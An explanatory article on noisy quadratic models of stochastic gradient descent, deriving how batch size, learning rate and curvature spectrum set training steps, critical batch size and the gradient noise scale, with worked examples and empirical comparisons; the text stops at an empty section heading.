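# Noisy quadratic models of stochastic gradient descent: batch size, training time and the curvature spectrum

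## What is a noisy quadratic model?

A noisy quadratic model is a simplified mathematical model of neural network training. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, in small steps to reduce a measure of error. No formula predicts the outcome for a real network, so finding out what a different setting would do requires training again. The noisy quadratic model replaces the error measure with a bowl-shaped function, and the random choice of training data with random noise of known size. With these changes, a formula gives the average error at any step.

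Researchers use the model mainly to study batch size, the number of training examples used in each step. They want to know how many steps training takes at a given batch size, and which training algorithms gain most from bigger batches.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are. If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, its loss on that word is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a probability of 1/4, the loss is about 1.39.

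The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. In a toy network with a single parameter θ and loss L = θ², the slope at θ = 3 is 6, so the loss falls if θ decreases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, called the learning rate η, from the parameters, then repeats from the new point. With η = 0.1, the first step moves θ from 3 to 2.4. Distill's *Why Momentum Really Works* gives the popular picture of a man walking down a hill by the steepest path.

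Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses an estimate, the average gradient over a minibatch of B random examples, such as 256 images out of a million. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of the noise by B.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how quickly the slope changes from place to place. For two parameters with L = ½(100θ_1² + θ_2²), the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In most problems the steep and flat directions lie at an angle to the parameter axes, so the off-diagonal entries are not zero. The eigenvectors of the Hessian give these directions, and its eigenvalues h_i are the curvatures along them. In the example the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so the loss surface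 is a steep-sided valley with a nearly flat floor. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100.

A large condition number makes training slow even without noise. *A Toy Model*, Grosse's chapter of notes for a University of Toronto course, shows that gradient descent diverges once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the valley above, that limit is 0.02. At η = 0.01, the steep direction reaches its minimum in one step, but the flat direction covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step, so more than a third of the initial distance is left after 100 steps.

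### Why batch size matters in practice

If training time depended only on the amount of arithmetic, the best batch size would be one. In *Stochasticity and Parellelism*, a lecture from the same course, Grosse (2021) argues that a hundred updates on one example each take as much arithmetic as one update on a hundred examples. The small updates are better, all else being equal, because each gradient is computed at the latest parameters.

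Hardware changes the answer because a graphics processor carries out many multiplications at once, so an update on ten examples takes little longer than an update on one. Once the batch uses the processor's full capacity, the time per update grows in proportion to B, but several machines can then split the batch and combine their gradients.

Bigger batches therefore shorten training, up to a point. While noise dominates the gradient, doubling the batch can halve the number of steps, which leaves the total computation unchanged and, with enough hardware, halves the training time. Once the gradient estimate is accurate, averaging over more examples improves it little. If doubling the batch saves only a quarter of the steps, training still ends sooner, but the total computation rises by half.

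Engineers who train language models still face these choices. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared training runs with batches of 128K to 2M tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They point out that larger batches can raise throughput, but that keeping the same performance per example is hard and often requires new hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the engineer picks before training).

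To find the batch size at which returns diminish for one network, an experimenter has to train it at many batch sizes and retune the learning rate at each. Careful large-scale experiments of this sort can take weeks or even months, according to *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019), whose simulations of a noisy quadratic took seconds.

### The model and its assumptions

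Let θ_i be the distance from the minimum along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian, and let d be the number of directions. The loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σ h_i θ_i²,

with the sum running from i = 1 to d and the curvatures in order from largest to smallest. The exact gradient in direction i is h_i θ_i. SGD works with a noisy version, h_i θ_i plus a random error with mean zero and variance c_i/B, where c_i is the noise variance of a single example. Each step subtracts η times this noisy gradient from θ_i.

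For example, suppose h_i = 2, θ_i = 3, c_i = 16 and B = 4. The exact gradient is h_iθ_i = 6, and the noise has variance c_i/B = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. With η = 0.1, one step moves the parameter to 2.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A batch size of 16 would give the same average but reduce the standard deviation to 0.1.

Placing the minimum at zero and aligning the axes with the eigenvectors doesn't make the model less general, at least for SGD. Grosse's course notes explain why using a sheet of paper with the contours of the loss and the downhill arrows drawn on it. If you slide or turn the sheet, the arrows still point the same way relative to the contours. The argument fails for optimizers (rules that turn gradients into updates) such as Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, because their steps depend on the directions of the axes.

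The model makes five substantive assumptions. The first is that the loss is exactly quadratic. It has one minimum value, no h_i is negative, and the slope in each direction is proportional to the distance from the minimum along that direction.

The model also assumes that the curvatures stay fixed throughout training. This is always true of an exact quadratic, but a loss can look quadratic over any short stretch of training while its curvatures change from one stretch to the next. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found that the curvatures of a language model do depend on how far training has gone.

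The model also assumes that the noise variance c_i/B is the same at any distance from the minimum, which is false in general. Dang and colleagues write the gradient covariance of a single example as a function of the parameters, and Grosse gives a simple case where this dependence makes a drastic difference. In linear regression with error-free labels, the correct weights fit every example perfectly, so every example's gradient is zero there and the noise vanishes. SGD can then converge exponentially fast, whereas under constant noise the excess loss can fall no faster than in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

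A fourth assumption is that the noise lines up with the curvature, so that the error along one eigenvector of the Hessian is uncorrelated with the error along any other. Rotating the axes cannot always arrange this, because the axes are already chosen to make the Hessian diagonal, and the noise covariance need not be diagonal in the same axes. Zhang and colleagues call the assumption nontrivial, but defend it on the ground that the gradient covariance is close to the Hessian when a network's predictions are close to the true distribution of the data. Under this assumption, no direction affects any other, and a problem in d unknowns splits into d problems in one unknown.

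Finally, the model treats each minibatch as a new independent sample, so there is no memorization and no gap between training loss and test loss. Many real runs pass over the same dataset repeatedly. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) analyzes an extreme case, a linear model trained on the same batches in the same order in every pass. The errors then recur from pass to pass, so the noisy quadratic model's independent noise no longer describes them.

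The model only requires assumptions about the mean and variance of the noise, because the expected value of a quadratic loss depends only on the mean and variance of each θ_i. Some versions also assume that the noise is Gaussian.

### How a quadratic can stand in for a network

Grosse notes in *Taylor Approximations* that symmetries in networks make most neural network training non-convex, meaning that the loss does not curve upward everywhere. There are two ways to get from such a loss to a quadratic.

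The older way is a Taylor expansion. Near a point θ_0, a smooth loss almost equals a quadratic built from its value, its gradient g and its Hessian H at that point:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ_0) + gᵀ(θ − θ_0) + ½(θ − θ_0)ᵀH(θ − θ_0).

At a minimum, the gradient g is zero and the quadratic is bowl-shaped. Elsewhere, the Hessian H usually has some negative eigenvalues, and the quadratic falls without limit along those directions. A real loss does not fall without limit, so the expansion fails once the parameters move far enough.

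The other way is to linearize the network first and expand the loss afterwards. Write f(θ) for the network's outputs and J for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and replace f(θ) by f(θ_0) + J(θ − θ_0). The usual losses are convex functions of the outputs, and a convex function of a linear function is still convex. With squared error the result is already an exact quadratic. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, it takes one more second-order expansion. The curvature matrix of the final quadratic is the Gauss-Newton matrix

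G = average over examples of JᵀH_L J,

where H_L holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G has no negative eigenvalues. The full Hessian equals G plus a term that comes from the bending of the network function itself, and Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that this extra term disappears if the network makes the best possible prediction on every training example.

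Linearization is accurate while the parameters stay close to θ_0. Zhang and colleagues appeal to theory from 2018 and 2019, which showed that in wide enough networks the parameters stay close to their starting values throughout training. This defence is weaker at practical widths and learning rates, where Meterez and colleagues observe that J changes quickly as the network forms features, making a linearization at the starting point inaccurate. They instead linearize again at points during training, so the question becomes how long each quadratic stays accurate.

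There is also an empirical argument for quadratic models. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) note that Hessian-free optimization, which minimizes a quadratic approximation at each step, often fits deep networks in orders of magnitude fewer updates than SGD. They infer that quadratics capture much of what makes training hard. The inference is reasonable, but such methods build a new quadratic at every step. Their success supports using a series of quadratics, and gives little evidence that a single one can model training from start to finish.

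### From learning rates to batch sizes

The model began as a way to set learning rates. In *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2012) modeled the loss on each training example as a parabola. All the parabolas have the same curvature h, but their minima scatter around the true minimum with variance σ². The gradient of a random example is then the true gradient plus noise of variance h²σ², which is c_i in the notation above. This variance is constant because the parabolas share the same curvature. If their curvatures varied, their slopes would differ more the farther one moved from the minimum.

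From this picture Schaul and colleagues derived the learning rate that lowers the expected loss most on the very next step. At distance D from the minimum, in one dimension, it is

η = (1/h) · D²/(D² + σ²).

Far from the minimum, the learning rate is close to 1/h, the best choice without noise. It falls to half that at D = σ and keeps shrinking as D decreases. The resulting algorithm estimates these quantities from the gradients during training, and it roughly matched SGD with learning rates found by systematic search.

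Two years later, Martens gave a more general analysis, building on work by Murata from 1998. For SGD on a convex quadratic with constant noise covariance, the average position of the parameters moves exactly as it would without noise, and the noise only adds spread around that average. Martens noted that, with a constant learning rate, this result strictly holds only if the loss is quadratic.

Wu and colleagues then studied the noisy quadratic of Schaul and colleagues and found a flaw in the rule derived from it. Choosing the best learning rate for the next step is also best in the long run in one dimension, but in a quadratic with 1,000 directions of very unequal curvature, this greedy policy cuts the learning rate far too early. A cut lowers the loss immediately by reducing the fluctuations along steep directions, but it also slows progress along flat directions, which hurts the loss only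 later. The same problem appeared in real networks, where automatic tuning with a horizon of 100 steps picked learning rates too small by several orders of magnitude.

Zhang and colleagues made batch size the main subject in 2019. They computed how many steps various optimizers need at each batch size on a noisy quadratic, then compared the pattern with experiments on five network architectures across three image-classification tasks and one language-modelling task. Interest revived in 2026 with language models. Li and Maddison (2026) fitted an extended version of the model to measured losses to forecast the losses of larger training runs, in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. Dang and colleagues used the model to explain why the ranking of optimizers changes with batch size.

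All of these uses require values for the curvatures h_i and the noise variances c_i, which the model's definition does not supply. Zhang and colleagues set h_i = 1/i with d = 10,000 and made c_i equal to h_i, and they state that the qualitative behaviour of optimizers in the model depends on such choices. An early example is the greedy learning rate, which does no harm in one dimension but does in a thousand. A prediction of the model may therefore hold for nearly any noisy bowl, or only for a particular spread of curvatures, or only while the noise stays constant and the bowl keeps its shape. Anyone applying the model to a real network needs to know which of its conclusions still hold when its assumptions fail.

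## How does batch size set the number of training steps?

Batch size B appears in the noisy quadratic model only in the noise variance, which is c_i/B in direction i. The directions do not affect one another, so the expected loss is a sum of terms, one for each direction.

### The expected loss in one direction

Drop the index i for now, and let θ(t) be the distance from the minimum after t steps. One step of SGD removes a fraction ηh of that distance and adds a random error of variance η²c/B. The mean m and the variance v of θ therefore follow two recursions:

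m(t+1) = (1 − ηh) m(t)

v(t+1) = (1 − ηh)² v(t) + η²c/B.

The first line has no noise term because the noise averages to zero. In the second line, each step shrinks the variance left by earlier steps and adds new variance. In the earlier example (h = 2, c = 16, B = 4 and η = 0.1, starting at θ = 3), a second step takes the mean from 2.4 to 1.92 and the variance from 0.04 to 0.0656.

The average of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the expected loss is ½h(m² + v). Write A for m² + v. Squaring the first recursion and adding the second gives

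A(t+1) = (1 − ηh)² A(t) + η²c/B.

A stops changing when the amount that each step removes equals the amount that it adds. Solving for that value and multiplying by ½h gives the steady-state risk, the expected loss that noise sustains however long training lasts:

R = ηc / (2B(2 − ηh)).

The gap between A and its final value shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηh)² at every step. After t steps, then,

expected loss = (1 − ηh)^(2t) × starting loss + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] × R.

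The first term is the initialization error, the part of the loss left over from the starting point. The second is the loss due to noise, which starts at zero and rises towards R. In the example, the starting loss is 9 and R is 0.11, so the expected loss after one step is 0.64 × 9 + 0.36 × 0.11, or 5.8. Training still converges only if ηh is below 2.

Wu and colleagues had already derived recursions of this kind for SGD with momentum, and Zhang and colleagues gave the closed form above for plain SGD. When ηh is small, R is close to ηc/(4B), which does not contain the curvature h. Martens reached the same limit for the whole problem, where the noise floor is η/4 times the sum of the noise variances over all directions.

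### Speed against noise

A larger η removes the initialization error faster but raises the steady-state risk. A larger B lowers the steady-state risk without affecting the initialization error. Every result in this section follows from these two facts.

Suppose a single direction has h = c = 1, a starting loss of 0.5 and a target loss of 0.01. With B = 1 and η = 0.02, the steady-state risk is 0.00505 and the expected loss reaches the target after 114 steps. Doubling η to 0.04 would remove the initialization error about twice as fast, but it would also raise the steady-state risk to 0.0102, so the expected loss would never reach the target.

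Doubling B as well solves the problem. With η = 0.04 and B = 2, the steady-state risk is 0.0051 and the loss reaches the target after 57 steps. Training takes half as many steps and uses the same number of examples, 114.

Neither learning rate is the best for its batch size. At B = 1, the fastest fixed rate is about 0.034, which reaches a loss of 0.01 in 86 steps. Noise accounts for about 0.0085 of that loss. A tuned learning rate brings the noise close to the maximum that the target loss allows, because a lower rate would take more steps.

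In this one-direction problem, a large enough batch reaches the target loss in one step. With η = 1, that step removes all of the initialization error and leaves a loss of 1/(2B), so a batch of 50 is enough. This works because η = 1/h removes all of the initialization error in a direction of curvature h. When the curvatures differ, no single η does this for every direction.

### Ten thousand directions

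Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 directions with h_i = c_i = 1/i. They drew each starting distance from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and counted the steps to an expected loss of 0.01. Li and Maddison started from the same curvatures and noise.

The starting loss is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, which is 4.89. For small η, the steady-state risk is η/(4B) times the same sum, or 2.45η/B. The values below use the fixed learning rate that reaches the target in the fewest steps at each batch size, found with the exact formula. The last column is a lower bound, explained at the end of the section.

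| Batch size B | Best fixed η | Steps to target | Examples used | Lower bound on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 6,020,000 | 6.0 million | 500,000 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 604,000 | 6.0 million | 50,000 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 62,100 | 6.2 million | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 10,400 | 10.4 million | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 7,300 | 73 million | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1.98 | 6,800 | 680 million | 5 |

Up to a batch size of about 100, the number of steps needed to reach the target is close to 6 million divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch therefore halves the steps, which is called perfect scaling. Beyond a batch size of about 10,000, adding examples saves almost no steps, because training would take about 6,700 steps even without noise.

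When the batch size B is small, noise limits the learning rate η. At the best learning rate, noise contributes 0.0083 of the final loss and initialization error contributes 0.0017. Reducing initialization error to 0.0017 requires ηt, the learning rate times the number of steps, to reach about 20,500. Keeping the noise contribution at 0.0083 requires η to be about 0.0034B. Dividing 20,500 by 0.0034B gives about 6.02 million/B training steps.

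At large B the noise is negligible, and the steepest direction limits the learning rate instead. Its curvature is 1, so η has to stay below 2. Each step therefore covers at most about 0.02% of the remaining distance along the flattest direction, which has a curvature of 1/10,000. The flattest 5,000 directions account for only 7% of the starting loss but about 96% of the loss left when noiseless training reaches the target. Almost all of the 6,700 steps are needed to reduce the loss in these directions.

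### Where the two regimes meet

Smith, Elsen and De call the small-batch regime noise dominated and the large-batch regime curvature dominated. Grosse points out in his lecture that the same equations cover both regimes, which differ only in which of the two constraints on η matters more.

The perfect-scaling line, 6.02 million/B, crosses the noiseless minimum of 6,700 steps at a batch size of about 900. That crossing is one reasonable definition of the critical batch size, the point beyond which a bigger batch saves few steps. The actual curve moves gradually from one limit to the other over a hundredfold range of batch sizes. With the best fixed learning rate, training takes 3% more steps than perfect scaling would at B = 100, about 10,900 steps at B = 900 (some 60% more than either limit), and about 10% more than the noiseless minimum at B = 10,000.

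The critical batch size also depends on the target. For a target of 0.001, the exact formula gives about 88 million/B steps at small B and 11,300 at large B, and the two lines cross near a batch size of 7,800. This is almost nine times the critical batch size for a target of 0.01. Most of the increase comes from noise. The stricter target requires η/B to be nearly ten times smaller, but it takes less than twice as many noiseless steps because the initialization error shrinks exponentially. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, harder targets also seemed to have larger critical batch sizes.

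The critical batch size therefore depends on the loss function, the optimizer and the stopping point. A short run that stops at a high loss may gain little from noise reduction at any batch size, while a long run to a low loss can benefit from very large batches. Practical estimates such as the gradient noise scale, a ratio of gradient variance to squared gradient size, must account for the same dependence.

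Perfect scaling can occur even when the variance of the noise is not constant. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) studies linear regression, where the noise grows with the distance from the minimum. For a fixed total number of examples, the lowest achievable risk is the same at every batch size up to a critical one. This result holds asymptotically, for long training.

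### Why the best learning rate grows with the batch

In the table, the best learning rate grows in proportion to B until it nears its upper limit. This is the linear scaling rule, which follows from the loss formula in a few lines.

When ηh is small, (1 − ηh)^(2t) is close to e^(−2ηht), and the steady-state risk is close to ηc/(4B). Let N = Bt be the number of examples so far, and write the learning rate as η = rB. Then ηt = rN and η/B = r, so the expected loss in direction i is approximately

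e^(−2h_i rN) × starting loss + [1 − e^(−2h_i rN)] × rc_i/4.

The batch size no longer appears, so two runs with the same r have the same expected loss after the same number of examples. The r that reaches the target with the fewest examples is therefore the same for every small batch. This makes the best η proportional to B (the linear rule) and the number of steps proportional to 1/B (perfect scaling). Both results follow from the same approximation. The derivation doesn't use the 1/i curvatures, which only determine the best value of r, here 0.0034, and the batch size at which the approximation fails.

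The argument extends beyond quadratics. Dang and colleagues describe a version that models SGD in continuous time with a stochastic differential equation, in which the learning rate η and batch size B appear only as the ratio η/B. If this continuous description is accurate, runs with the same ratio should have the same distribution of parameters after the same number of examples.

A more elementary argument appears in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), by Goyal, Dollár and colleagues. Compare k steps on small batches with one step on all of those examples together. If the gradient hardly changes over the k small steps, multiplying the learning rate by k makes the single large step land in about the same place. The authors call this a strong assumption, and the quadratic makes it easy to check. Take k = 10:

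- If ηh = 0.01, ten small steps leave 90.4% of the mean distance and one large step leaves 90%.
- If ηh = 0.1, ten small steps leave 35% and the large step leaves nothing.
- If ηh = 0.3, ten small steps leave 3%, while the large step throws the parameter to the far side of the minimum, at twice its original distance.

For small ηh, ten steps with learning rate η and batch size B add about 10η²c/B to the variance. One step with ten times the learning rate and ten times the batch size adds the same amount, (10η)²c/(10B).

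The rule η = rB stops working at large B because η approaches 2/h_1, the stability limit of the steepest direction, which does not depend on B. In the 1/i problem, the rule would reach this limit at a batch size of about 590. The best learning rate departs from the rule at smaller batches, because the factor 2 − ηh_1 in the denominator of the steady-state risk gets small. At η = 1.63, the noise in the steepest direction is more than five times what the small-rate formula gives.

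The rule can also be derived roughly from a single step. In the one-step rule of Schaul and colleagues, a batch of size B divides the scatter σ² by B. The resulting learning rate grows in proportion to B while σ²/B is much larger than the squared distance from the minimum, then levels off at 1/h. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a training report for language models, uses a similar argument to predict both regimes, but treats it as an intuition for the turnover, not an exact estimator. That caution is sensible because one-step tuning fell far short over long runs in Wu and colleagues' work.

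Noise that varies with position can produce the same curve for another reason. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) solves a linear model in which noise grows with the distance from the minimum. This noise can make training diverge at a learning rate that would be safe with exact gradients. The largest stable rate is proportional to B for small batches and levels off at the curvature limit once B exceeds the effective rank, roughly the number of input directions that carry substantial variance. In the noisy quadratic model, noise is constant, so too high a rate at small B leaves training stable but stuck above the target. An experimenter who observes linear scaling therefore cannot infer from it which type of noise is present.

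### The linear rule on real networks

Goyal and colleagues tested the rule by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. They raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 images and multiplied the learning rate by the same factor of 32. Accuracy held steady, and training time fell from 29 hours to one with 256 graphics processors instead of 8. Accuracy dropped rapidly when batches exceeded about 8,000 images.

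The rule needed an adjustment at the start of training, when the network changes quickly and the gradient does not stay constant over k steps. Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs (passes through the dataset). An exact quadratic with fixed curvatures has no such early phase. But if a real network's largest curvature falls early in training, the stability limit rises, and a learning rate that would make training diverge at first becomes safe later.

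Goyal and colleagues set the learning rate by the linear scaling rule, so their experiment shows that the rule works over this range, but not that it is the best choice. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, searched for the best rate at each batch size. They trained a Wide-ResNet, another image classifier, for 200 epochs on the CIFAR-10 images, so every run used the same number of examples. For plain SGD, the best learning rate was proportional to B up to about 512 and constant after that. Test accuracy and final training loss did not depend on the batch size below that point and got worse above it.

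The 1/i model behaves the same way with a fixed number of examples. After 6 million examples with a tuned learning rate, the expected loss is 0.010 at both B = 1 and B = 100, but 0.028 at B = 1,000. The largest batch has too few steps to make progress in the flat directions.

Results for ResNet-50 were similar, though they came from single runs. As Smith and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 and then to 4,096, the best learning rate for plain SGD rose from 1 to 4 and then to 8, whereas the linear rule would have given 16. Accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that the best learning rate rose linearly and then levelled off when they tuned plain SGD on two small image classifiers.

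The position of the plateau varies a great deal. When Smith and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet without batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network, performance with plain SGD began to degrade at a batch size of about 8 instead of 512. The largest usable learning rate had become much smaller. In the model, a larger curvature h_1 in the steepest direction would have this effect, because it lowers the learning-rate limit 2/h_1 and the line η = rB then reaches that limit at a smaller batch size. The experiments support the shape of the predicted curve, but they give no reason to expect the 1/i setting to predict the critical batch size of any particular network.

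The linear rule failed for one of Smith and colleagues' networks, an LSTM (an older type of language model). Its best learning rate grew with the square root of B before leveling off. They suggest that correlations between consecutive batches of text could be responsible, since the rule assumes independent noise, but they did not test this explanation.

The derivation also applies only to SGD. For AdamW, most of the published rules that Dang and colleagues collected scale the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

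### How few examples could suffice?

Perfect scaling means that training needs the same number of examples at every small batch size, but that number could still be higher than necessary. Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated optimizers with a statistical bound on how much any method can learn from N examples.

The gradient of one example is a noisy measurement of where the minimum lies. Someone who knows the curvature h_i can divide the gradient by it, which gives the distance to the minimum plus an error of variance c_i/h_i². With c_i = h_i, that variance is 1/h_i. Averaging N independent measurements brings it down to 1/(Nh_i), and multiplying by ½h_i turns it into a loss of 1/(2N). Steep and flat directions contribute equally, so with d directions the total is

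risk = d/(2N).

If the noise is Gaussian, no unbiased estimate of the minimum can do better. For d = 10,000 and a target of 0.01, N must be at least 500,000, so training takes at least 500,000/B steps.

The word "unbiased" matters when N is small. After 100 examples the formula gives a risk of 50, but an optimizer that never moved would have a loss of only 4.9. A method that also uses the average starting distance from the minimum can achieve a lower risk than the formula gives. This makes almost no difference at the 0.01 target, where the best such method still needs about 495,000 examples.

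The bound also depends on the noise. If c_i differs from h_i, the same calculation gives a risk of 1/(2N) times the sum of c_i/h_i, so the same amount of noise adds more risk in flatter directions. Martens notes that the simple form, with d in place of the sum, holds only if the network's predictions match the distribution of the data. The bound also does not apply to Grosse's regression example, where the noise vanishes at the minimum.

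SGD can reach the bound in the one-direction problem. There d = 1, so the bound for a risk of 0.01 is 50 examples, and a single step with η = 1 and B = 50 achieves it. In the 1/i problem, SGD uses far more examples than the bound, 12 times as many at small batch sizes with a tuned fixed learning rate.

Much of this waste occurs because, with a fixed η, each new step shrinks the influence of earlier examples, fastest in steep directions. At B = 1 and η = 0.0034, the final position along the steepest direction is only as accurate as an average over about 590 examples, although training used 6 million. A smaller η would average over more examples but move too slowly along the flat directions. Lowering η late in training avoids most of this trade-off, and the best decaying schedules that Zhang and colleagues computed come close to the bound at small batch sizes.

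At large batch sizes, SGD needs far more steps than the bound. With B = 1,000, the bound is 500 steps, but training at the best fixed learning rate takes 10,400. Zhang and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate does not help at these batch sizes, because the remaining steps are needed for slow progress along flat directions rather than for averaging out noise.

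## How are critical batch sizes estimated and measured?

Researchers can calculate the critical batch size of a noisy quadratic from its curvatures and noise variances. For a real network, they either estimate it from the gradients of one training run or measure it by training at many batch sizes. The usual estimate, the gradient noise scale, comes from a one-step version of the quadratic argument.

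### The best single step

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how far one well-chosen step can lower the loss. Let G be the exact gradient at the current parameters, H the Hessian there, and Σ the covariance matrix of a single example's gradient. To second order, one SGD step changes the expected loss by

−η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The terms in brackets are the cost of curvature, GᵀHG for the intended movement and tr(HΣ)/B for the random movement. The learning rate that lowers the loss most is

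η = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG).

The expected fall in loss is its best value without gradient noise, |G|⁴/(2GᵀHG), divided by the same factor 1 + B_noise/B, where B_noise is the full gradient noise scale. Doubling the batch size B nearly doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than B_noise, but adds almost nothing when B is much larger.

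If all curvatures were equal, H would cancel and leave the simple noise scale,

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|².

McCandlish and colleagues used the simple noise scale for most of their tests because it doesn't require the Hessian, though they call its assumption of equal curvatures unrealistic.

Suppose a quadratic has two directions with curvatures 9 and 1, a gradient of 1 in each, and noise variances of 90 and 10. Then |G|² = 2, GᵀHG = 10, tr(Σ) = 100 and tr(HΣ) = 820. The simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 50, and the full one, tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG, is 82. Without noise, the best learning rate is 0.2, and one step at that rate lowers the loss by 0.2. At a batch size of B = 82, the best learning rate and the expected decrease in loss are both half as large. Doubling the batch size from 8 to 16 raises the expected decrease from 0.018 to 0.033, while doubling it from 820 to 1,640 raises it only from 0.182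 to 0.190.

The simple noise scale takes almost no extra computation to measure when several processors share a batch. The average squared length of a minibatch gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes determines both |G|² and tr(Σ). For example, if the average is 12 for batches of 10 and 3 for batches of 100, then |G|² = 2 and tr(Σ) = 100. One processor's gradient can serve as the small-batch gradient, and the average over all processors as the large-batch gradient.

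### The trade-off between steps and examples

The same formula leads to a prediction for a whole run. A batch of size B needs 1 + B_noise/B steps to make the progress of one noise-free step, and those steps use B + B_noise examples. Let S be the total number of steps to a target loss and N the total number of examples. Adding up over the run gives

S = S_min + N_min/B and N = N_min + B·S_min,

where S_min is the number of steps without noise and N_min is the sum of the noise scales at those steps. Eliminating B leaves a hyperbola:

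(S/S_min − 1)(N/N_min − 1) = 1.

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as N_min/S_min, which in this derivation equals the average noise scale over the run. If S_min is 1,000 steps and the critical batch size is 500, a batch of 50 takes 11,000 steps and 550,000 examples. A batch of 500 takes 2,000 steps and a million examples, both twice their minimums. A batch of 5,000 takes 1,100 steps and 5.5 million examples.

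### Why one step is not a whole run

The derivation assumes that each step lowers the next loss value as much as possible. Wu and colleagues showed on the noisy quadratic that such greedy steps do badly over long runs, and McCandlish and colleagues saw the same on neural networks. When McCandlish and colleagues trained with a fixed learning rate instead, the average update settled at about twice the length of the best single step. On a quadratic, a step of twice the best length leaves the expected loss unchanged. This happens in steep directions that have reached their steady state, while training still makes slow progress along the flat ones.

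For example, in the problem with 10,000 curvatures h_i = 1/i, the full noise scale starts at about 1.4 and the simple one at about 6. In a small-batch run with the best fixed learning rate for a target loss of 0.01, they level off at about 810 and 3,500 within the first few percent of the steps, when the loss is still about 60 times the target. They stop changing because random fluctuations along the steep directions by then make up almost the whole gradient. Those fluctuations depend on η/B, not on the distance left to cover in the flat directions.

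Even so, 810 is close to 900, the batch size where the two limiting lines for this problem cross. For a target of 0.001, the full noise scale levels off at about 7,600 and the lines cross near 7,800. With small batches, the target loss fixes the best ratio η/B, so η would reach its stability limit, 2/h_1, at a particular batch size. The plateau of the full noise scale and the crossing point agree because both lie within a factor of about 1.5 of that batch size. The simple noise scale is four times too high because it does not weight directions by curvature. Other curvatures or other noise would change these factors, so the plateau and the crossing point need not agree on other problems.

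The simple noise scale also depends on η/B in real training. When McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut η/B by a factor of 16 while training an image classifier and a language model, the noise scale rose by a factor of about 16, then returned to roughly its old value afterwards. A noise scale measured at too low a learning rate is therefore too high.

### The first tests of the noise scale

To test the prediction, McCandlish and colleagues trained each task at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate at each, and fitted the hyperbola to the steps and examples needed. The curve fitted most tasks well. The table compares the critical batch sizes from these fits with the simple noise scale, both averaged over training.

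| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Noise scale ÷ critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 200 images | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN house numbers | 500 images | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 900 images | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 images | 30,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder on SVHN | 40 images | 2 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word language model | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Dota, one against one | 3 million frames | 300,000 | 0.1 |

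The simple noise scale separates tasks that need batches of hundreds from tasks that can use millions. It is a crude estimate of the critical batch size for a single task, ranging from 20 times too low to 8 times too high. For the SVHN classifier trained with SGD, McCandlish and colleagues also measured the full noise scale, which was closer to the critical batch size than the simple noise scale.

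### Measuring the whole curve

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) counted the training steps needed to reach a target error, without using any theory of gradient noise. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer. For each batch size, they retuned the learning rate, momentum and any decay schedule, usually with 100 trials that did not diverge. As the batch size grew, every combination showed perfect scaling, then diminishing returns, then no further benefit.

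The batch size at which returns diminished varied widely. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 benefited from much larger batches than VGG-11, an older image classifier without batch normalization. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, benefited from larger batches than LSTMs. The best learning rate usually rose with the batch size but sometimes fell, and it did not consistently follow a linear or square-root rule.

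Dataset size had no consistent effect on the batch size at which perfect scaling ended. Training on a random half of the ImageNet images lowered that batch size, but training on half of the classes, with about as many images, did not.

### Model size or data size?

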